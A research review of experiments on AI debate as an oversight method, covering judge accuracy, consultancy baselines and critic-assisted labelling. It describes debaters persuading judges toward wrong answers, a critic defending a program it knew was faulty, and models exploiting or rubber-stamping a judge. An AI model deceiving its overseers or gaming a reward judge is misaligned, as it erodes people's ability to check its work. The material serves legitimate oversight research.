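Most experiments on debate give a judge a question with one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the judge picks the right one. This is similar to labelling answers in training, but easier, because in training the policy chooses the answers and all of them may be wrong. Most of these experiments also prompt existing models to debate instead of training them, so the debaters have had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. The experiments can show whether a debate gives a judge useful information, but not whether a policy trained on the judge's verdicts would improve.

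The studies up to 2024 used models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which much stronger models have since replaced. The studies' accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, but their designs still affect how researchers interpret the evidence on debate.

### A story that the judge cannot read

The early studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In the usual set-up, two debaters read a story and defend different answers to a question about it. The judge sees the question, the two answers and what the debaters write, but not the story. The debaters therefore know more than the judge even if they are no more capable, which let researchers imitate a weaker model supervising a stronger one.

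The questions came from a hard subset. Most people who had 45 seconds to look at the story got them wrong, while those with unlimited time got them right. Later studies used only science-fiction stories, so judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge.

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the text wrote a convincing argument for each of two answers, and other people, who had not read all of it, tried to pick the right one. The arguments did not help the second group choose correctly. A follow-up later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and people again did about equally well with and without the arguments.

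*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first positive result. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. The judge could not read the story, but could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software marked these quotations as genuine. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy months after the debates had begun, when the group of participants had changed.

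Michael and colleagues also scored how well judges knew when they were right. If a judge gives the right answer a probability $p$ at the end and has continued the session $t$ times, the score is

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

A judge who stops at once and reports 50% scores −1. One who continues twice and reports 90% for an answer scores about −0.25 if it is right and about −3.4 if it is wrong. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people. Judges of consultancies usually picked the right answer, but their confident mistakes lowered their scores so much that they would have done better on average by reporting 50% at the start.

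When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotes it had already used and did little to answer its opponent's arguments. It also argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

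### More persuasive debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from language models by selecting among their arguments. Each debater wrote 16 versions of an argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds and had the same total length as consultancies. The table gives the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly in each study.

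| Study and debaters | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | People | – | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | People | – | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |

A language model that could read the story got 92.5% right. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and one with full access to the text:

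$$\frac{75.6 - 48}{92.5 - 48} \approx 0.62$$

Human judges were more accurate than model judges with every method, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate verdicts in which people were at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. The model judges were overconfident, favoured longer arguments, and sometimes accepted quotes that the software had marked as unverified.

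Khan and colleagues then varied the debaters' persuasiveness by building 20 debaters from four language models. They ranked the debaters by how often each won, which requires no answer key. Debaters won more often when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. When two copies of the same model debated, the judge was more accurate if the model was more persuasive, but in consultancy greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. The researchers suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for right answers, so selecting for persuasion mostly improves their ability to argue for wrong ones, though in a debate the opponent improves too.

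This result matters for training because picking the most persuasive of several arguments is a mild form of optimisation against the judge. But the result has not generalised well. Kenton and colleagues compared oversight methods in 2024 and found that stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy on tasks with a text hidden from the judge, but made little difference on other tasks. Choosing the best of four arguments instead of using the first had no clear effect on accuracy.

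Longer debates did not help either. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker judges got worse as the debate went on. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. In theory, a rebuttal protects a correct answer from a misleading critique, but these debaters had not been trained to use rebuttals.

Two other studies trained the debaters. According to Khan and colleagues, Radhakrishnan (2023) used reinforcement learning on single-round QuALITY debates, with language models as judges. Kenton and colleagues describe the results as promising, but note that Radhakrishnan also trained the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen and colleagues, trained open models on debates against themselves. As its title states, the judge became more accurate. However, the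 judge again could not see the story, and the experimenters assigned the right answer to each debater exactly half the time. The debaters may have learned to choose better quotes, which helps little when the judge can already see the whole text.

### What the quotes contribute

Hiding the story from the judge makes it hard to tell why debate helps. Suppose a question asks why a character left a ship, and one sentence in the story gives the reason. The honest debater quotes that sentence, which gives the judge evidence it lacked. The judge may then answer correctly without being any better at assessing arguments. By contrast, a judge of a mathematical solution usually has the whole solution already. A debater can point to a faulty step, but the judge still has to work out whether the step is wrong.

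Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotes mattered by running debates with arguments only, with quotes only, and with both. Judges were most accurate with quotes only, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments only. Being able to argue in its own words helped the debater defending the wrong answer more than the one defending the right answer.

Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to discover this. Experiments with images have a similar problem. In the framework described in *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), the judge cannot see the picture that the debaters discuss. According to the paper, an eloquent model can lead such a judge to a false conclusion by inventing a description.

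Kenton and colleagues' study also suggests that the benefit came mainly from access to the evidence. In their tasks with a hidden article, every judge, even the weakest model, Gemma 7B, was more accurate after reading the article than after reading a debate about it.

Debate can still help by supplying evidence. In the New York University study, judges reached 84% accuracy even though debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. If a policy produces a record too long for a judge to read carefully, a critic that finds the few important lines could improve the label. The QuALITY results are much stronger evidence for this use of debate than for the idea that debate helps a weak judge follow reasoning beyond its ability.

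### When the judge can see the whole task

Kenton and colleagues tested debate with and without hidden information, using nine tasks and 128 questions from each. Three tasks had an article that only the debaters could read. In five others, called *closed* tasks, the judge had the same information as the debaters. These covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, graduate-level science, formal logic and grade-school mathematics. The ninth combined text and images, and the judge could see both. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters, and four models of different strength served as judges.

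Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Its advantage over a judge answering alone was much less consistent, as the table shows.

| Judge | Hidden article: debate against judge alone | Closed tasks: debate against judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

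On the task with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and the judge alone did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the debates, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, had nothing to learn from them. If so, only GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are relevant tests, and only GPT-3.5 showed a significant gain. This is weak evidence for debate, because with four judges tested, a single result at p = 0.037 could be chance. The researchers also proposed their explanation after seeing the results. Others can test it, because if it is right, debate should help most when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to understand them. Elasky and colleagues' results on programming problems fit this, since debate's lead over consultancy shrank when they used a stronger judge.

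The judges' training may also have put debate at a disadvantage, because developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly and rarely on judging an argument between two other models. Kenton and colleagues suggest that even a little training in judging debates could help. They also found that asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict made no difference or lowered its accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own poorer reasoning instead of the debaters'.

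A small replication on grade-school mathematics problems gave a similar result, with debate only slightly better than consultancy and often no better than the judge alone. Unlike on QuALITY, more persuasive debaters did not make the judge more accurate.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, examined how debate changes as the models become more capable. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Judges performed better as their general ability rose, while the debaters' performance stayed flat, as one would expect in a zero-sum contest. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because a capable judge might remain effective against very persuasive debaters. But a more capable judge would also answer more of these questions correctly alone, so the trend is not evidence that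 debate helped.

### Consultants who must defend a wrong answer

Debate's most consistent advantage is over consultancy, but the way researchers set up consultancy makes it easy to beat. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues all made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues did this to create a worst case for training on human feedback, in which a model has learned to argue for false answers, and to start the judge with even odds, as in a debate. Kenton and colleagues say that assigning answers this way probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

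The figures from Michael and colleagues show how much the assignment matters. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. An overall accuracy of 74% then implies about 88% when the consultant defended the right answer, assuming equal numbers of each. If consultants defended the right answer in a share $a$ of sessions, and judges trusted them to the same extent, accuracy would be

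$$0.88\,a + 0.60\,(1 - a)$$

Accuracy with consultancy is 74% when $a$ is 0.5 and reaches debate's 84% when $a$ is about 0.86. If the policy were right 90% of the time ($a$ = 0.9), consultancy would look slightly better than debate.

For training, however, how often the judge accepts wrong answers matters more than its overall accuracy. The wrong answer won 16% of the debates, compared with 40% of the consultancies in which someone defended it. The even split between consultants defending right and wrong answers does not explain this difference, because the 40% counts only those defending wrong ones. It is uncertain whether a person trying to deceive the judge is a good model of a policy that is wrong without trying to deceive.

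Kenton and colleagues also tested open versions of both protocols, in which the model argues for the answer it would choose on its own. In open consultancy, the judge usually agreed with the consultant, whether the consultant was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge was slightly less accurate than in open consultancy when the model's answer was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy on closed tasks was about the same for both methods because the model was usually right. On tasks with a hidden article, the judge was more accurate with open consultancy.

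Open debate would give a better reward than open consultancy on closed tasks, as measured by $J$, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. This is because it lowers the acceptance of wrong answers by more than it lowers the acceptance of right ones. A study that reported only accuracy would miss this. But beating either form of consultancy does not show that debate beats ordinary single-judge labelling, because even open consultancy shows the judge a persuasive argument, which single-judge labelling does not have to do.

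Fixed sides can also distort the debates. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and reduced this by choosing the most plausible wrong answer and revising the prompts. A debater that concedes makes the judge's task easier, and a model trained to win might not concede. Fixed sides also force models to disagree even when both would give the same answer. The forum post *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* argues that debaters should be free to propose the same answer, and that experimenters should train the judge on exactly what they want it to produce.

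Results depend so much on the set-up that we can learn little about one oversight method from tests of another. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) make this criticism of the debate experiments in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* and propose a common test for comparing methods.

### Newer models and human judges

The most recent large study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used stronger models and withheld no information from the judge. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Judges chose a statement before and after each debate.

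The study recruited 507 people across five experiments and balanced them so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Accuracy before the debate was therefore near or below 50%. The AI judges in the table were not given any such belief.

| Judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
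| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | below 0.01 |

Debate therefore made one AI judge clearly more accurate and another much less accurate. The two other small open models that Carro and colleagues tested also became less accurate, though not significantly. Gemma-3-4B fell to about chance, similar to the result for Gemma 7B two years earlier. Reading two fluent arguments seems to make a very weak judge less accurate than reading none.

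The contrast between people and AI models is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Most of the AI judges were already right at least 85% of the time, which left little room for improvement. When Carro and colleagues used a prompt to give half the AI judges a false belief, so that they too started near 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. Some AI judges can therefore gain from debate when they start with accuracy similar to people's, although a belief imposed by a prompt may be harder to give up than one a person already holds.

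The evidence that debate helps people is also limited. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who read a consultancy and rose among those who read a debate, but the debate group started ten points lower. It finished about nine points higher, a difference that could easily be chance with around a hundred people in each group. People who read a debate still answered more than 40% of questions wrong.

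When a prompt gave AI judges a belief about the topic, the effect of debate often depended on whether that belief was true. With debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was given the true view, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was given the false one. Among other judges given the false view, GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Debate therefore does not reliably correct a judge that starts with a systematic error, and it may give the judge more reasons for what it already believes.

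Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges, again with imposed beliefs. After reading a debate, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed it and had to agree on an answer, which lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give way to the majority whether or not it was right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels drawn at random from five models. Discussion didn't help people, but a majority vote among people who had read the debate was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate.

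## Debate and single-judge labels compared on the same answers

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with a judge working alone. In both cases the judge had to accept or reject a single answer written by a model, as it would in training. They released results for programming and logic in May 2026 and added mathematics in June. They trained no models, so their experiments measure how accurate the labels are, not what a policy would learn from them.

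### The models, tasks and formats

The programming problems came from CodeContests+, where a program is correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell is right.

In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote the answer and also criticized it, and a weaker model judged. Working alone, the stronger models solved 61% to 74% of the problems. The judges solved 52% to 65% of the programming problems, but on the puzzles Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% and Claude Opus 4.5 only 29%.

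The judge labelled the answers in four formats: on its own, after open consultancy ("consultancy" in the tables below), after openings-only debate and after full debate. The first format is ordinary single-judge labelling, though Elasky and colleagues call it "opening-only consultancy".

The researchers used the same answers across formats, so a change in the label comes from the added text. The Gemini pairing is a partial exception, because its one-sided formats used the same problems but not always the same answers.

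### Gains over consultancy and over the judge alone

Elasky and colleagues treat debate versus consultancy as the important comparison, but a developer who already uses a single judge needs to know whether adding a critic improves on that judge. The table gives both comparisons in macro-F1 points on a 100-point scale.

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Full debate minus consultancy | Openings-only debate minus judge alone | Full debate minus judge alone |
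|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +18.5 | +17.2 |
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +17.7 | +18.7 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +14.0 | +15.2 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +2.3 | +1.0 |

The last column is the difference between the published scores. The researchers calculated 95% intervals for the column before it: 14.6 to 22.5 points for the larger Qwen pairing, 7.4 to 27.9 for Gemini and 3.6 to 24.0 for Opus. The logic intervals are wide because there were only about 120 puzzles, compared with nearly 1,000 programming problems.

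The positive result also holds against single-judge labelling in the same three pairings. In the other two pairings, neither comparison shows a clear effect. The researchers estimate that they could have missed a gain over consultancy of up to about 3 points for gpt-oss and 5 for the smaller Qwen pairing.

### Which mistakes the critic removes

Elasky and colleagues say that debate helps mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. Their error counts support this when debate is compared with consultancy. Each cell below gives the percentage of all answers that were wrong but accepted, then the percentage that were right but rejected.

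| Debater / judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, logic | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, logic | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

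Debate produces fewer wrong acceptances than consultancy in the three pairings that benefit, by 7.3, 10.0 and 9.2 points, while wrong rejections hardly change. Compared with the judge alone, the larger Qwen pairing still gains on code by rejecting more wrong answers, but much of the gain on logic comes from accepting more right ones. Opus 4.5 could solve few of the logic puzzles, and when it worked alone it often derived a slightly wrong rule and rejected a correct grid. Debate nearly eliminated these rejections, but the judge accepted slightly more wrong answers than it did alone.

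Debate still made the Opus judge's labels better overall. It raised Rad and colleagues' $J$, one minus the sum of the two error rates, from about 0.25 to 0.52 for the Opus judge and from about 0.29 to 0.62 for the larger Qwen judge. But the share of wrong answers that the Opus judge accepted rose from about 40% to 47%, so a policy that learns to exploit patterned false positives would have at least as many to exploit after debate.

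Consultancy makes judges more likely to accept an answer. On the logic puzzles, a proposer's explanation helped the judge recognise a correct rule but also made incorrect rules look convincing. The critic's opening made incorrect rules less convincing, while the explanation still helped the judge recognise correct ones.

### When a critic helps

The critic can find the proposer's mistakes even though both are the same model, because models often check answers better than they produce them. This was true in every pairing. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and judged 76% to 91% of answers correctly. Debate still failed in two of the pairings, so this advantage doesn't predict where debate will help.

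Elasky and colleagues found that two other conditions matter. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarising it. The critic's own score, calculated here from its published error counts, illustrates the first condition.

| Debater / judge | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after openings-only debate |
|---|---|---|---|
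| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, logic | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, logic | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the top three rows, the critic scores 12 to 20 points higher than the judge, and the judge ends up with roughly the critic's score. In the bottom two, the judge can't improve by following the critic. The gpt-oss critic scores lower than the judge because it endorses too many wrong programs.

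For the second condition, Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' responses and recorded whether each judge had done work of its own, such as tracing the code on an input. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in which the judge had done such work.

| Debater / judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Openings-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 94 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
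| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, logic | 78 | 88 | 100 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, logic | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 67 | 82 | 16 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 61 | 67 | 25 | 53 |

When a critic was present, the two lowest-ranked judges largely stopped checking for themselves. They weighed or repeated what the critic said, although they could have tested it.

The evidence for the first condition is stronger than for the second. The two conditions hold or fail together in all five pairings, so these results cannot show that both are needed, and the critic's lead over the judge is enough to account for them. A judge that simply copied a better critic would improve as much as one that checked it, and a judge that carefully checked a worse critic would gain little. The critic's lead and the benefit of debate are also linked partly by arithmetic, because a judge that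 does badly alone leaves room for a larger lead and a larger improvement.

Elasky and colleagues became more doubtful about the judges' checking when they rewrote their post in June. They reported that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The figures were 0.903 and 0.564 for gpt-oss, and 0.775 and 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pairing. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, where judges would do worse anyway, so the drop in recall overstates the critic's influence. Still, the researchers concluded that much of the judges' behaviour was probably "rubber stamping", despite instructions to verify everything. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the larger Qwen judge's verification rates of above 90%. Perhaps a judge can trace an example through the code and still let the critic decide the verdict.

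### Three debates in detail

The researchers illustrate the success of debate with a programming problem called *Construct a tree*. The program receives two numbers, $n$ and $s$. It must build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$, or print "No" if there is no such tree. The total is smallest when every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has size $n$ and the other $n-1$ subtrees have size 1, giving

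$$n + (n-1) = 2n - 1$$

The submitted program rejected a request only if $s$ was less than $n$. For $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, it should have printed "No", since the smallest possible total is 5, but it printed "Yes" and a tree with a total of 5. The judge working alone repeated the examples from the problem statement, added one trivial case, and accepted the program. After a debate, the judge tried $n = 3$, $s = 3$ and rejected it.

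Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with pointing out the bound of $2n-1$ and supplying a failing case, but in their published transcript the critic argued that the program was correct. While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out the right bound and noticed that the program might fail for $n = 2$, $s = 2$. It defended the program anyway because it had already chosen that side and was instructed always to present its side as correct. The proposer then dismissed inputs like $n = 2$, $s = 2$ as unimportant edge cases. The judge found the failing case on its own and marked both debaters wrong.

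Debate on a logic puzzle had a similar result. The proposer's predicted grid contained the whole input twice, in opposite corners. The critic noticed the second copy but could not say what should be there instead, and agreed with the proposer. The judge checked the examples again, saw that the input appeared exactly once in each output, and rejected the answer, which had 165 wrong cells. In consultancy, the judge had accepted an answer to the same puzzle after checking only the parts the consultant had pointed to.

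In both debates the critic's label was wrong, but the judge made good use of a doubt that the critic had raised and then dropped. A critic's reasoning can therefore be more useful than its label. Such cases cannot be common, though, because the judge's overall score was so close to the critic's.

The researchers illustrate failure with a gpt-oss debate about a short program that takes a number $n$. By their account, the program fails at $n = 0$, where it should print 1. The critic points this out, but the judge dismisses the objection by citing a special case for $n = 0$ that the code doesn't contain, and accepts the incorrect program with 99% confidence. If this is accurate, the judge had been given the decisive fact and could have confirmed it with one step of checking.

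The published transcript also contradicts this account. The program in it begins by checking whether $n = 0$ and, if so, prints 1, as the judge wrote. The program failed the hidden tests, so its error is presumably elsewhere, perhaps in the step that rounds $n$ up to a power of two. On this reading, the critic's objection was false, and the judge was right to dismiss it but wrong to accept the program.

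These discrepancies weaken the explanation but do not affect the macro-F1 scores, which depend only on verdicts and test results. The case descriptions draw on the same automated review that produced the verification rates, and no person had checked a sample of that review for reliability.

### Why not let the critic label the answers?

If judges end up giving the same score as the critic, a developer could leave out the judge and use the critic's verdict as the reward. The researchers' tests with the larger Qwen debaters give reason to consider this. They gave the same programming answers and debates to two judges, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B, the model that also played proposer and critic. Each judge used the original prompt, then a simpler one that left out several instructions to be sceptical.

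| Judge and prompt | Judge alone | Consultancy | Openings-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

Without a critic, the score depends heavily on the judge and the prompt. With the critic's opening, the score stays at about 0.85 whatever the judge or prompt, close to the critic's own score of 0.86, so the judge seems to contribute almost nothing to these labels.

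The table also shows that the simpler prompt cuts debate's lead over consultancy from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and the lead of openings-only debate over the judge alone from 18.5 to 10.1. Elasky and colleagues regard the lower figure as more reliable for this pairing. They suggest that the sceptical instructions had led the judge to reject correct programs. Those rejections can't fully explain the change, because they made up only 4.7% of all answers with the original prompt, and removing all of them would raise the score to about 0.71, not 0.746.

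Replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model, without debate, raised the score to 0.801, about three quarters of the gain from adding the critic. The same model scored higher, 0.86, when it read the answers as the critic. The difference may come from the critic's instructions to solve the problem first and to list difficult test cases and work through them. The single judge was not tested with those instructions, so part of the apparent benefit of debate could come from a better prompt.

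The argument for keeping the judge concerns trust more than accuracy. Developers turn to debate because they may not be able to rely on a strong model's verdicts, especially on its own work. Zhou's experiments showed how much more often a model can accept its own wrong answers once training rewards it for doing so. Giving a weaker judge the final say is meant to limit the influence of a mistaken or dishonest critic. But no critic in these experiments had been trained to mislead anyone, so the judge had little deception to guard against, and judges often followed the mistakes critics did make. The results favour using an honest critic directly when it classifies better than the judge, and they give little reason to think the judge would resist a dishonest one.

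Most of the critics' mistakes were missed errors. Of all answers, 7% to 20% were wrong but endorsed by the critic. Critics rarely invented objections to correct answers on the logic puzzles (0.8% to 1.7%) but did so more often on code (3.0% to 10.7%). The researchers think this is because a false rule has to fit several visible examples, while a false account of what a program does can sound plausible to a judge that doesn't run it. A judge that could run code might catch these invented objections.

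### Further speeches and a second consultant

Full debate rarely changed the judge's verdict from the one reached after the critic's opening. The verdict was the same in both formats on 99.2% of answers for Gemini, 96.3% for the larger Qwen pairing and 94.1% for Opus. The exception was the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, which changed 104 rejections to acceptances and 28 acceptances to rejections after the extra speeches. These changes were right no more often than they were wrong, and the macro-F1 score dropped slightly.

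The debaters rarely used the extra speeches to correct themselves. In one logic debate, the critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and called it an illegal colour. The proposer quoted the row back, but the critic repeated the claim. In a programming debate, the critic left out a line that updates a counter, and repeated its faulty calculation after the proposer pointed out the missing line. Because neither side could change its position, conceding served no purpose. The result therefore applies to untrained debaters producing labels, and does not settle whether rebuttals are useful in training, where debaters could learn to use them.

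Skipping the extra speeches saves much computation. On code, the larger Qwen pairing used about 21,000 tokens per problem with the judge alone, 31,000 with the critic's opening, 38,000 in consultancy and 60,000 in full debate, not counting the tokens used to write the original answer. For Opus, the estimated costs were $0.43, $0.76, $1.48 and $1.55, respectively.

To check whether debate wins only because it uses more computation, the researchers doubled the number of consultants. Two consultants each wrote and defended an answer without seeing the other's work, and the judge labelled both. Compared with one consultant, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717 for the larger Qwen pairing, which could be due to chance, and fell from 0.694 to 0.638 for the smaller one. In this test, adding more one-sided argument did not substitute for a critic. But the second consultant defended its own answer, so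 the judge never got a second opinion on the first. The researchers also did not test using the extra tokens to give a single judge longer reasoning or several independent verdicts.

### The mathematics results

Elasky and colleagues originally left mathematics out. In their pilot debates, models often reached the right number through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems released within the previous few months. Only the final number is graded, so a critic that rejects a correct answer because of a nonsensical step is marked wrong. In one pilot debate, a critic endorsed an unproved claim that the whole solution depended on, and the answer happened to be right.

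In June the researchers added three sets of olympiad problems anyway, having corrected many of the labels in one of them. Each pairing labelled answers to between 721 and 745 problems. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Debater / judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Openings-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
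| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The choice of baseline matters most here. Consultancy made every judge 7 to 11 points worse than it was alone, so debate could beat consultancy just by doing less harm. Elasky and colleagues count gpt-oss among the successes because full debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points, but the gpt-oss judge scored slightly higher alone than with full debate. The smallest judge scored 5 points lower with full debate than alone.

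Only the larger Qwen pairing improved on the judge alone, by 4.9 points with full debate and 6.8 with the critic's opening. The researchers count five of eight combinations of models and task in which debate helped, but debate beat single-judge labelling in four of the eight.

### Answer keys and the choice of tasks

In an earlier experiment by the same group, debate raised the judge's false positive rate to 90% on BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems, compared with 30% for the judge alone. The researchers attribute this to faults in the benchmark. One problem requires a series covering all the days between two dates, both included. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test requires nine. Both debaters wrote code that produced ten and the judge accepted it, which was counted as an error because the code failed the test.

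Their review found at least one such fault in 646 of the 1,140 problems, and they have since prepared a corrected version. Faulty tests make correct verdicts look like false positives, but they don't by themselves explain why debate produces three times as many false positives as a single judge facing the same tests. Running the debates again on the corrected problems would show whether the explanation is right.

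The group also dropped other benchmarks, some because the answer keys were unreliable and some because the models already solved nearly everything. These reasons are sensible, but they mean the published tasks are ones where debate had a fair chance to help. A developer's own tasks may be less suitable.

### A debate or a scaffolded grader?

A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that the set-up sounds like "a scaffolded grader", a judge with some extra machinery, rather than adversarial debate. The critic isn't required to oppose the proposer, and its prompt describes the exchange as a collaborative review that both sides can win. The reader argued that oversight research needs to test the adversarial version, in which one side tries to persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer.

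Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates are not adversarial. On Kenton's suggestion, they had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with open consultancy fair. They said they want to train models in both adversarial and collaborative debate, and they sketched a reward for the collaborative kind. If the critic disagrees with the proposer, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, neither gains, and both lose if they are wrong. This rule would not reward the two models for agreeing on a wrong answer, but it would also not reward a critic for recognising a right one.

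The reader's description seems accurate. The experiment shows that a second opinion from a stronger model improves a weaker judge's labels, but it doesn't test the central claim behind debate, that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

The same reader worried that debate could score higher even if both judges were guessing, because macro-F1 favours a judge that accepts and rejects in balanced proportions, and consultancy makes judges accept more. The researchers calculated what guessing would score at each judge's acceptance rate. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, guessing would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a difference of about 1 point, whereas the observed difference was 14 points. Accuracy was also higher in debate than in consultancy, by 7.6 points for that pairing, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus. The gains over consultancy are therefore real, though smaller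 in accuracy than in macro-F1.

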